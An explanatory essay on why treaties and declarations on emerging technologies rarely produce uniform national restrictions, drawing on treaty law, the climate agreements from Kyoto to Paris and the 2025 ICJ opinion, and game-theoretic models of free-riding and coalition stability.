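# Why international agreements on emerging technologies often fail to produce uniform national restrictions

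## Shared goals, permitted means and uniform restrictions

Governments use treaties and political declarations to try to control emerging technologies that can do harm across borders, including human cloning, gene editing, autonomous weapons and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Governments that agree about the danger often adopt different rules. One country might ban an activity while its neighbour licenses it and another publishes voluntary guidance. The agreements therefore often fail to produce a uniform restriction, meaning a limit that is equally strict and equally enforced in every country it is supposed to cover.

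National restrictions on emerging technologies differ partly because no world legislature can pass a statute for every country. A state takes on a treaty duty by consenting to it, and it can consent to the whole treaty, to part of it (if the treaty allows that) or to none of it.

### How a treaty binds a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on how states consent to treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the agreement is called.

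A negotiated text goes through several steps before it binds a state. Negotiators first adopt the text. At an international conference, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule, so a text can be adopted over the objections of states that never intend to join. States then sign. A signature can bind a state at once if the treaty so provides, but many treaties also require ratification, a separate act by which the state confirms its consent. Where ratification is still to come, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* treats signature as a sign of willingness to continue with the process. In the meantime, the signatory's one duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. States that did not sign can usually join later by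 accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

The treaty must also meet its own conditions for entering into force, commonly a minimum number of ratifications, which can take years. The Vienna Convention dates from May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. According to the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, governments adopted the Doha Amendment in December 2012 to set emission targets for some states for 2013 to 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

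Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A party ordinarily cannot use its own national law to excuse a failure to do so. A state that is not a party to the treaty has no duties under it.

### Reservations and opt-outs

A state can sometimes join a treaty without accepting all of it. It does so by making a reservation, a statement on signing or joining that excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for that state. A state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only other specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

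A reservation can make a treaty's obligations differ among its parties. Suppose that a treaty open to the whole world has ten parties so far, and that one of them enters a reservation excluding inspections. If the other nine accept it, the reserving state need not admit their inspectors, and they need not admit its inspectors. The nine must still admit one another's inspectors. Ten states form 45 pairs, so the treaty applies in full between 36 pairs and without inspections between the other nine.

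Objecting to the reservation has limited effect. If the objecting state still wants treaty relations with the reserving state, the inspection clause does not apply between them. It can instead refuse treaty relations with that state altogether, but then the rest of the treaty does not apply between them either. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that raises no objection within twelve months of notice (or by the time it joins, if that is later) counts as having accepted the reservation. However, the Vienna Convention requires every party to accept a reservation if the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state consented only because the whole treaty would apply among all of them.

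Unlike a reservation, an opt-out is part of the treaty text that negotiators write. The treaty may let a party exclude a chapter or choose between alternative provisions, and the party must make clear which provisions it accepts. Negotiators can also move contested duties into an optional protocol, a separate instrument that states may join or ignore. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* calls the result a "two-tier system", in which some parties to the main treaty have more duties to each other than the rest do.

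### Declarations, framework agreements and protocols

Many agreements on technology are not treaties. An agreement's legal status depends on whether the participants intended to create legal duties, not on its title. The United Nations guide describes the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as a statement of aspirations, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty. Intention can be hard to establish, and governments sometimes disagree afterwards about which kind of document they adopted.

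The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, is working on the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the definition that the Commission's drafting committee provisionally adopted. Under it, a non-legally binding agreement is a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law. The committee included "as such" because these agreements can still matter legally, for example by helping to interpret a treaty or by producing binding effects within a country's legal system. A government that ignores a political declaration may face diplomatic consequences, but it has not broken a treaty.

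Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, observes that the first international responses to a new technology are typically declarations, recommendations or technical guidelines, and that any firmer rules that follow mostly codify what already exists. If he is right, differences allowed by the early texts have a fair chance of surviving in the later rules.

A framework agreement is a binding treaty that sets a goal, general duties and procedures, and leaves the specific measures to later treaties or to each country. A protocol, as the word is used here, is one of those later treaties. It adds specific duties and binds only the states that join it. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes this method as a two-step process in which states first accept underspecified obligations and later fill them in. The standard example is the Vienna Convention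 for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, which supplied the framework, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which supplied the specific duties.

A framework convention lets states begin cooperating before they have settled the difficult questions, but it does not guarantee that they will ever settle them. Villalobos and Maas favour such a convention for AI, though they warn that it could be as ineffective as many of its predecessors unless it contains strong, specific obligations on some issues from the start.

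### Four grades of uniformity

A government can sincerely agree to a goal without agreeing to the means of achieving it. A hypothetical case shows how widely governments that share a goal can differ on the means.

Imagine that ten countries conclude a treaty with one operative sentence: each party shall take effective measures to prevent the synthesis of dangerous viruses. Biologists can build some viruses from DNA that companies make to order, so a government could intervene at more than one point. Four of the countries require laboratories to hold a licence. Three require DNA companies to screen their orders and refuse suspicious ones. The last three ban the work outright. All ten share the goal, and all ten have passed a law to pursue it. Whether their rules are uniform depends on which of these is meant:

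- **Same words:** every country has accepted an identical text.
- **Same legal standard:** the law in every country forbids, permits and requires the same things, under the same definitions.
- **Same strictness:** every country also draws the line in the same place when it applies that standard.
- **Same effect in practice:** the activity is equally difficult to carry out everywhere.

The ten countries joined the same treaty, but copying its wording into their national statutes would do little to make their restrictions uniform. One government might read "dangerous viruses" as smallpox and its close relatives, while another might include any virus that can infect humans.

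Suppose ten countries have different legal standards for assembling a listed virus. A biologist who assembles one commits a crime in three of the countries, needs a permit in four, and may proceed in the other three if she can get the DNA. Suppose the countries then negotiate a protocol that requires them all to use licences, with a common list of viruses and a common test, under which the authority may grant a licence only if the laboratory's containment is adequate. If the protocol sets only a minimum, the three countries with bans can keep them, and the standard still differs. If it requires full harmonisation, those three must give up their bans, which they may well refuse to do.

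Even if states accept a protocol that requires adequate containment, their national authorities may apply that standard with different strictness. One authority might accept a locked room and a trained technician, while another requires sealed laboratories with filtered air. To close this gap, the protocol would have to specify the containment level itself or give licensing decisions to a common body.

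Even when countries adopt the same rule, its effects can differ. One country might employ forty inspectors and another only two, who rarely leave the capital. Countries also have different numbers of skilled biologists and private laboratories, so the same rule, equally enforced, may stop a great deal of work in one country and almost none in another. A uniform restriction requires equal strictness and enforcement, but not identical effects, which no government could promise.

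The four grades are not quite a ranking of protection, because countries can achieve similar effects under different legal standards. In the original arrangement, thorough screening might stop nearly as many people as a ban. Different laws alone are therefore weak evidence that protection differs, though they make it harder to compare. There is no common unit for measuring a screening duty against a licence, and a government that wants to do very little can use that difficulty to avoid scrutiny. The uncertainty matters a good deal for this threat, because a virus made in the most permissive of the ten countries can infect people in the other nine.

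### Four sources of difference

National rules may differ because a state stayed out of the agreement, used an option that the text permits, accepted a duty it cannot carry out, or broke a duty it could have met. To an outside observer, all four cases can look like a country without an effective limit.

Under the invented treaty, a country could let anyone order the DNA of a listed virus without failing to comply. If it signed but never ratified, it has no duty to prevent such orders beyond the limited duty of a signatory. A valid reservation has a similar effect for a single clause. If the country ratified, it may still comply by licensing laboratories and leaving DNA companies unregulated.

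A country fails to comply with an agreement if it enacts a screening law but has nobody able to run it, or if it deliberately exempts its national champion from the law. These failures need different remedies. Money and training can help a government that lacks inspectors, but they will not persuade one that prefers the exemption. Remedies for noncompliance do not apply to a state that never joined the agreement or to one that made a choice the agreement permits. Uniform restrictions in those cases would require a different agreement or more parties to the existing one.

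### Obligations of conduct and of result

How much a weak state owes depends on the type of duty it accepted. An obligation of conduct requires a certain effort, whatever the outcome, such as the duty to cooperate in developing technologies that reduce greenhouse gas emissions. An obligation of result requires a stated outcome, such as the duty to produce and publish a national inventory of emissions. The International Court of Justice gave both examples, which come from the same article of the 1992 climate convention.

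A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to reach the objective. If it does use them, it has complied even if it misses the objective. Under an obligation of result, it is in breach if it fails to bring about the required outcome. A poor country that did everything it could may therefore have complied fully with a duty of conduct even if its protection is much weaker than a rich neighbour's, and the agreement permits that difference.

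Lawyers do not draw a sharp line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. The International Law Commission, in its commentary on state responsibility, says the distinction may help to show when a breach has occurred but is not exclusive. The International Court of Justice agrees that some duties have features of both, and adds that neither type is inherently more onerous. It also says that states required to adopt policies to limit emissions cannot meet that duty by passing a policy as a formality, because the policy must be capable of achieving the required goal.

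Neither type produces uniform rules automatically. Under a duty of effort, states with more means must do more. A duty to achieve an outcome usually lets states choose their own methods, as the treaty on viruses did. Such a duty yields a uniform restriction only when the required outcome is itself a limit, for instance when every party must end production of a named substance by the same date.

### What counts as failure

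Differing national rules are therefore not always a failure, because some agreements never aimed at uniformity. The climate treaties rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, which the Court reads to mean that the measures which can be expected of all states "are not the same". Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each party sets its own emissions target. The parties never promised to set identical targets, though a critic can fairly argue that the targets are too weak to meet the shared goal.

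A treaty can leave states some discretion and still bind them. For example, some clauses of the 1992 climate convention require states only to "give full consideration" to the needs of poorer countries. The Court held that this wording gives parties some discretion but that the duty is still binding.

An agreement can therefore meet its stated aims and still leave a dangerous gap if the problem required the same limit everywhere and the negotiators accepted something weaker. The ten countries in the example might all be fully complying when someone assembles a virus in one of them.

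## National discretion in framework agreements: the climate treaties

Under the climate treaties, states can meet their legal duties and still miss their common goal. Between 1992 and 2015, governments tried a general duty with almost no numerical targets, then negotiated targets for the richer countries, and finally targets that each country sets for itself. National measures varied under all three arrangements, but for different reasons.

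### The 1992 convention

The objective of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The convention does not specify that level, so a government could accept the objective without accepting any particular cut in its own emissions.

The convention gives different groups of countries different duties. All parties must keep greenhouse gas inventories, cooperate on technology and run national programmes against climate change. The industrialised countries in Annex I, which include Russia and other formerly communist states, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. The drafters put that level and the deadline, the end of the 1990s, in separate sentences, and the word "aim" made it hard to call the two together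 a binding target. The rich countries in Annex II, a shorter list, must also help poorer countries pay to carry out their commitments.

These lists apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, under which a state's duties depend on its contribution to the problem and its means of dealing with it. These criteria can conflict, and the principle contains no rule for weighing them. A state that grew rich in the last thirty years, for example, may have plenty of money but a small share of historical emissions. The annexes are also outdated, because they reflect which countries were rich in 1992. South Korea, Singapore and China have never been in Annex I, although China is now the largest emitter.

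### Kyoto's negotiated targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for the Annex I countries but none for developing countries. Together, the Annex I countries were to cut their emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008 to 2012. Negotiators bargained over the individual targets instead of using a formula, and the results ranged from an 8% cut for the European Union and 7% for the United States to no change for Russia and a permitted rise of 10% for Iceland. The European Union then divided its target among its members, with Germany taking on a cut of 21% while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%.

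The Kyoto Protocol's targets bound each country to a result but let it choose the means, such as taxing fuel, regulating power stations or buying credits for cuts abroad. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30% of the excess. Russia's limit was binding but required no further cuts, because its industry had collapsed after 1990 and its emissions were already far below the limit, which left it with a surplus to sell.

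The Kyoto Protocol's main problem was limited participation. Months before the conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and no president ever submitted the protocol for ratification. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise well above its target, and left in 2012 before the penalty could apply. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused targets for the second period, which ran to 2020. The states that accepted second-period targets produced only about 15% of the world's emissions.

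All the countries that remained bound by their targets to the end of Kyoto's first commitment period met them, some by buying credits. That record is better than Kyoto's reputation suggests, but hard to interpret. The binding targets may have changed what these governments did, or the governments that would not have complied may have already stayed out or left.

### From commitments to contributions

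At a conference in Warsaw in 2013, governments invited every country, rich or poor, to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution". The decision used "contribution" instead of "commitment", which many developing countries associated with the duties of Annex I countries, and it left the legal status of the contributions open. One of the two co-chairs of the talks, writing for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED, 2021), recalls that the two of them proposed the decision themselves. Some people held that chairs may propose text only when the parties ask for it. The co-chair writes that the concept would never have become a reality if the two had accepted that view.

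Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party files a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a document stating what it intends to do about its own emissions. The agreement has no annexes and no table of targets, so each country now in effect interprets its own differentiated responsibility.

### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement* begins with a collective goal. Parties "aim" to reach a global peak in emissions as soon as possible and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of the century. The goal is not divided among the parties, so it is difficult to see how a single party could breach it.

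Under Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive contributions that it "intends to achieve". This is an obligation of result, but it requires a party only to produce and maintain a document, not to achieve the contribution set out in it. Parties also "shall pursue" domestic measures with the aim of achieving their contributions. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, classes the Agreement's duties on emissions as binding obligations of conduct, so a party can miss its target without breaching them.

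Article 4 uses weaker verbs for ambition. Each new contribution "will" go beyond the previous one and reflect the party's highest possible ambition. "Will" falls between a duty and a prediction, and in practice the party is the first judge of what was possible. Developed countries "should" keep taking the lead with absolute, economy-wide targets. Developing countries "should" keep increasing their efforts, and the text encourages them to move towards economy-wide targets over time. A party "may" adjust its contribution at any time to raise its ambition, but the article does not expressly forbid lowering it.

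The Paris Agreement uses "shall" for procedural duties. Parties must file a new contribution every five years, explain it clearly enough for others to understand, and account for their emissions.

Each country decides almost everything that determines how strict its climate policy is. It chooses the size and type of its target, the base year, the gases and sectors covered, and whether to pursue the target with a tax, a ban, a subsidy or something else. Many developing countries also make part of their target conditional on receiving foreign money.

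### The dispute over "shall" and "should"

The sentence about developed countries nearly prevented an agreement. On 12 December 2015, the last day of the conference, the French presidency circulated a text it presented as final. Earlier drafts had said that developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide absolute targets. The new text said "shall", while the sentence on developing countries kept "should".

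US lawyers noticed the word, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. The Obama administration planned to join the Agreement without asking the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes. The administration reasoned that it could do so if the Agreement added no binding emission target to the duties the Senate had approved in 1992.

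After diplomats conferred, the French presidency treated "shall" as a drafting mistake. An official of the UN climate secretariat read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, brought down his gavel before Nicaragua's delegate could object, and the delegate complained afterwards.

Even if the Paris Agreement had used "shall" instead of "should", each developed country would have chosen its own percentage. But "shall" would have bound those countries to one type of target, an absolute cut across the whole economy, and the type of target matters a great deal. It would also have restored a legal distinction between rich and poor countries that the rest of the Agreement had softened.

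### Three pledges of 30%

A hypothetical country emits 100 million tonnes a year, and its economy grows by 5% a year. After ten years, its gross domestic product (GDP) is 1.63 times what it was. If better machines reduce its emissions per unit of GDP by 2% a year without any new policy, its emissions grow by 2.9% a year and reach 133 million tonnes in year ten.

The government wants to announce a 30% cut. It could promise to emit 30% less than today, 30% less per unit of GDP, or 30% less than a projected baseline, which is its own forecast of emissions without new policy. It can inflate that forecast. If it assumes growth of 7% a year and no improvement in machines, the baseline for year ten is 197 million tonnes.

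| Pledge for year ten | Permitted emissions (million tonnes) | Compared with today | Compared with no new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below today's emissions | 70 | −30% | −47% |
| 30% less per unit of GDP | 114 | +14% | −14% |
| 30% below the realistic baseline | 93 | −7% | −30% |
| 30% below the inflated baseline | 138 | +38% | +3% |

One country could thus emit anywhere from 70 to 138 million tonnes under the same headline target. With the inflated baseline, it could meet its pledge by doing nothing. A pledge to cut emissions per unit of GDP would have to be set at 57% to match the absolute cut.

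The government of a growing country can have a legitimate reason to make its pledge per unit of GDP, because it does not know how fast its economy will grow. If growth turned out to be 2% instead of 5%, emissions without new policy would be about 100 million tonnes, and the GDP pledge would permit 85. That is still a cut of 14%, so the effort required does not depend on growth. An absolute target is much harder to meet if growth is fast, and a finance minister may refuse it for that reason.

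Countries have used all three types of target. The European Union has promised to cut its net emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. India has pledged to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 45% from 2005 levels by the same year. Turkey has promised to keep its emissions 41% below its baseline, which allows them to rise to about a third above their 2020 level. In 2025 Turkey's emissions rose by more than those of any other country except the United States, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

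Policies vary as much as targets do. Many governments charge for emissions through a carbon tax or a market in permits, though neither Kyoto nor Paris requires them to. In 2025 the World Bank counted 80 such taxes and markets, covering about 28% of global emissions, with prices ranging from less than a dollar a tonne to well over a hundred. The United States has no national carbon price, though some of its states have their own. China's national market has given power stations permits in proportion to the electricity they generate, so the total can grow with output, as it can under a pledge per unit of GDP. Carbon prices are an imperfect measure of strictness, since a country can also cut emissions substantially through bans, subsidies and efficiency standards.

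### Review without penalties

The Paris Agreement relies on public reporting to encourage countries to meet the targets they set for themselves. Under Article 13, parties report every two years on their emissions and their progress towards those targets, with some leeway for poorer countries. Expert teams check whether the reports are complete and consistent, but they may not judge whether a country's target is adequate. The system must also be "non-punitive" and respect national sovereignty.

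Under Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, governments hold a global stocktake every five years. It assesses collective progress, so it does not identify individual countries that have fallen behind. The first one ended in Dubai in 2023 and called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Parties must consider the outcome when preparing their next national contributions, but each decides how.

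Article 15 creates a compliance committee of twelve experts. The committee can open a case on its own initiative if a party has failed to file a contribution or a required report. If a party's reports show serious and persistent inconsistencies, the committee needs that party's consent to proceed. It can then offer advice, recommend a plan or issue findings of fact. It may not impose a penalty or examine the content of a target. If the country in the example used the inflated baseline but filed its contribution and required reports, the committee could do nothing about the baseline.

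Many parties submitted their new contributions late. The deadline was February 2025, but by September only 64 parties had submitted or announced theirs, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on that year's United Nations assessment. The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026), citing the UN secretariat's count, reports that the number had reached 154 by the end of August 2026. These parties filed 127 documents, because the European Union submits one for itself and its 27 members. Publicity and gentle pressure therefore eventually got most parties to submit, even without a penalty.

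### The Court on the limits of discretion

In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that a government has complete discretion over the content of its contribution. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu.

The Court held that parties have only limited discretion over what they put in their contributions. They must act with due diligence, making the serious effort expected of a state in their position, and the Court called this standard stringent because the threat is so grave. Each contribution must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal and must be more demanding than the last. On that reading, "will" in Article 4 expresses a requirement. The Agreement mentions both "well below" 2°C and 1.5°C, but the Court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal because the parties had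 since agreed on it in their joint decisions.

Like other duties of effort, this one varies between countries. It depends on each country's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, so the same pledge might be adequate from a poor country and inadequate from a rich one. The Court applied the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities without setting a formula for each country's obligations.

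That makes the duty difficult to enforce against any particular state. The Court said that the contributions, taken together, must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. If they are not, each government can say that its own pledge was adequate and that the others' were too small. To refute this, a judge would need a method for dividing the remaining emissions among countries, and governments have never agreed on one. The clearest cases would be against a party that files nothing, weakens its target without a reason, or announces a target and adopts no policy capable of meeting it. An advisory opinion is not binding in itself, though national courts can draw on it.

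The Court also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular agreement, requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with others to that end. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement keeps those duties but can no longer point to its treaty record as evidence that it is meeting them.

### Pledges, policies and projected warming

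Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions that national pledges would allow and the level consistent with the temperature goal. It released the latest edition in October 2026. According to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

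UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. It therefore compares countries' pledges with the lowest overshoot it still thinks possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow that path, emissions in 2035 would have to be 45% lower than in 2025. The new pledges, fully implemented, would cut them by 11 to 15%. Even if rich countries paid for all the conditional parts of the pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes too high, an excess equal to more than a quarter of what the world emits today.

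Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's projections for 2100. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent analysts at Climate Action Tracker, gives similar figures.

| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
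| Countries also meet their longer-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C (binding targets) or 1.9°C (all announced targets) |

On UNEP's figures, if every country kept its pledge for 2030 and 2035, projected warming would fall by 0.2°C and would still be 1.1°C above the goal. This comparison is rough, but it indicates that most of the shortfall comes from what the pledges permit rather than from countries breaking them. Better enforcement of the existing pledges would not reduce that part.

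After the United States left, UNEP replaced the American pledge with current US policies. The Mail & Guardian notes that this made the 0.2°C difference between pledges and policies look smaller, although governments overall had made little progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges. The longer-term targets would lower the projection by another half a degree, but most fall due around 2050, when few of the politicians who announced them will still be in office.

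Some pledges allow more emissions than current policies would produce. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), summarizing UNEP's findings, writes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, but that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than where current trends would take them. When a target allows more emissions than Climate Action Tracker expects under current policies, the tracker ignores the target and uses the expected emissions instead. Such targets are real cases of the inflated baseline in the example, and they make a country's compliance a poor guide to its effort.

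UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met their pledges. The projection is now 2.6°C. According to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), the American exit and revised figures for past emissions raised the projection, while the latest round of pledges, filed in between, made a negligible difference.

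### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump ordered the second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, one year after the United Nations received the notice (A News, *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect*, 2026).

His administration is also leaving the 1992 convention. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, and no other state has ever left, according to OKDIARIO's Spanish news report *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. Until then the United States remains one of the convention's 198 parties and still owes an inventory of its emissions, though it submitted no emissions data in 2025. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported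 that neither position had changed. Members of Congress at that month's climate conference in Turkey called for a return but had no power to bring one about.

Leaving the convention complicates any later return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new Senate vote. The Senate approved the convention in 1992 without a vote against, but this did not prevent the present withdrawal. In 2015, negotiators weakened a verb in the Paris Agreement so that a president could join without the Senate. It seems doubtful that the stronger verb would have kept the country in, even with the Senate's consent.

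### Participation or change

Supporters of the Paris design argue that many countries would not have joined without discretion. Kyoto set binding targets but ended up covering a small share of global emissions, whereas Paris brought in China, India and nearly everyone else. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that almost all other countries have stayed in, including Argentina, whose president is close to Trump. Projected warming has also fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C forecast when governments adopted the Agreement, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an account of UNEP's 2025 report in the Vietnamese journal Tạp chí Môi trường.

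Critics reply that discretion produced too little change. States joined because joining required little of them, and they kept the requirements light by choosing targets they expected to meet anyway. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others. Countries still have an incentive to benefit from others' cuts without matching them, since no penalty offsets it.

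Wide membership and few exits could mean that discretion won over reluctant states, or that membership demanded nothing of them. The fall in projected warming is also ambiguous. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but it also reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels would have cut some emissions without any treaty. Nobody can say confidently how much of the improvement is due to Paris, or how much of the growth in solar power is due to policies that Paris encouraged.

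A better test is whether the pledges get stronger with each round, which is how the Agreement was supposed to make up for weak first pledges. The critics have the better evidence so far, because the round due in 2025, the first to follow a global stocktake, barely changed the projections. Defenders can fairly reply that this round coincided with the American exit and that one bad round proves little. But the dispute also depends on whether a stricter treaty could have attracted large emitters and kept enough of them in to do better. Kyoto suggests that this would have been difficult. It gave some countries binding limits, but the United States never joined, and Canada left when its limit became expensive.

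## Incentives to stay out or to promise little

Economists and political scientists explain both Kyoto's limited membership and the weak pledges under Paris by the incentives a government faces when a treaty asks it to hold back for the common good. Their argument has four premises:

1. Restraint is costly to the country that practises it.
2. The benefits go to every country, including those that do nothing.
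3. Each government compares its own costs with its own benefits.
4. No authority above the states can make them join an agreement or keep to it.

If all four hold, each country has an incentive to free-ride, which means to benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. Countries will therefore restrain themselves less than they would all prefer.

The second premise fails for some subjects. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, notes that a state can charge one tariff to a treaty partner and another to an outsider, so the members of a trade agreement can keep its benefits to themselves. But a state has only one level of emissions of a pollutant and one stockpile of biological weapons, so outsiders benefit when it cuts either. The third premise is a simplification, since governments also respond to lobbies,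 habits and a sense of obligation. On the fourth premise, a paper from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, concludes that international agreements must be self-enforcing, meaning that the parties must have their own interest in keeping to them.

### A game with ten countries

Suppose that ten identical countries each decide whether to restrain a harmful activity. Each country that does so loses 10, and every country, itself included, gains 3 from its restraint.

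A country that acts alone gives up 10 and receives 3, a net loss of 7. Its own restraint leaves it 7 worse off however many others act, so without an agreement nobody acts and everyone gets 0. If all ten acted, each would give up 10 and receive 30, a net gain of 20. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Some of the countries now form a treaty, and its members act only if that makes them better off as a group. Three members would each receive 9 and give up 10, so they would not act. Four would each receive 12 and give up 10, for a net gain of 2. The six countries outside the treaty would each receive 12 and give up nothing.

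A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, which here means four members. A fifth member would net 5, but it would get 12 by staying out. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the country that left would drop from 2 to 0. A treaty of all ten would not last, because a country that left while the other nine kept restraining themselves would get 27 instead of 20. With four members, the ten countries together gain 80 out of a possible 200, and 72 of the 80 goes to the six outsiders. The model does not predict which four will join. Every country would rather be an outsider, so they may all wait for others to join first.

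The size of the stable treaty depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. The table keeps the cost at 10 and varies the benefit.

| Benefit to each country from one country's restraint | Members of the stable treaty | Gain per country if all ten act | Average gain per country under the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

In the first row, every country joins because the treaty is barely worth having, so a single departure would make it worthless to the rest. The economist Scott Barrett proved the general result for games of this kind. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with three countries or hold with 200, but *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that a treaty of about 200 countries can enforce itself only when the gains from cooperation are small. Two models in the earlier *Self-Enforcing International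 Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) gave similarly discouraging results.

In another standard version, with linear-quadratic payoffs, at most three countries take part. Harstad (2024) shows in *On International Cooperation* that this number can rise once countries also invest in technology and decide how long the treaty will last. A country that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so it will get a tougher target in the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest too little before each round of talks, especially under short agreements. A small coalition may still choose a short agreement, hoping that more countries will join the next one. A country that stays out therefore leaves everyone, including itself, with the worse short agreement, which makes free-riding less attractive.

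### Leakage

Some of the restricted activity may move to a country with weaker rules, an effect called leakage. For example, a factory that closes under one country's carbon tax might reopen across the border. If a third of the activity each member gives up moves to outsiders, each member's restraint benefits every country by 2 instead of 3, and the treaty's four members each lose 2. At least six countries would have to join before any member gained.

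Leakage gives outsiders a second reason to stay out, since they gain the business that members lose. Leakage disappears if all ten countries join, because no country is left outside the treaty for the activity to move to. In this example, a government that refuses to move before its competitors would be right that a treaty of only four countries fails, though it may still be using leakage as an excuse.

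### Penalties and their credibility

A country that leaves the ten-country treaty saves 10 and gives up 3, so it gains 7. Any penalty above 7 would therefore keep all ten in. If members of the four-country treaty could impose the same penalty on outsiders, the other six would join.

The members have to be willing to carry out the threat. A penalty such as a trade restriction usually hurts the countries that impose it as well. One country's restraint is worth 3 to each of the others, so if they would each lose more than 3 by punishing a country that refuses, they may prefer not to.

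The other nine countries could also threaten to end their own restraint for good if one left. If this threat were believed, nobody would leave, because a leaver would fall from 20 to 0. But to carry it out, the nine would have to give up the 17 that each would net by continuing without the tenth. FAO points out that after such a breakdown everyone would want to renegotiate and start cooperating again. Since everyone can foresee this, the threat is not credible.

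Barrett and Harstad disagree about the main difficulty. Barrett concludes that the difficulty of deterring free-riders, not of enforcing compliance, limits cooperation. In the ten-country treaty, a member gains 7 by either leaving or cheating, so a penalty large enough to stop one would also stop the other, provided the members notice the cheating. Harstad replies in effect that they may not notice in time. A government decides once whether to join but every day whether to comply, and a cheater can expect the others to keep their promises until they catch it. In the four-country treaty, a member's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it leaves openly, but a member that cheats secretly gets 9 until the others find out. Verification, or checking whether parties are doing what they agreed to do, therefore matters even in a treaty that no member wants to leave.

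### A pledge that everyone keeps

Suppose the ten countries give up on restraint and pledge something easier, such as replacing wasteful machines. Replacing them costs each country 2 and brings it 3 in benefits. Each country gains 1 whether or not a treaty exists, so each would have replaced its machines anyway. All ten join and comply without any threat of a penalty. An auditor would report full participation and perfect compliance, even though the pledge changed nothing.

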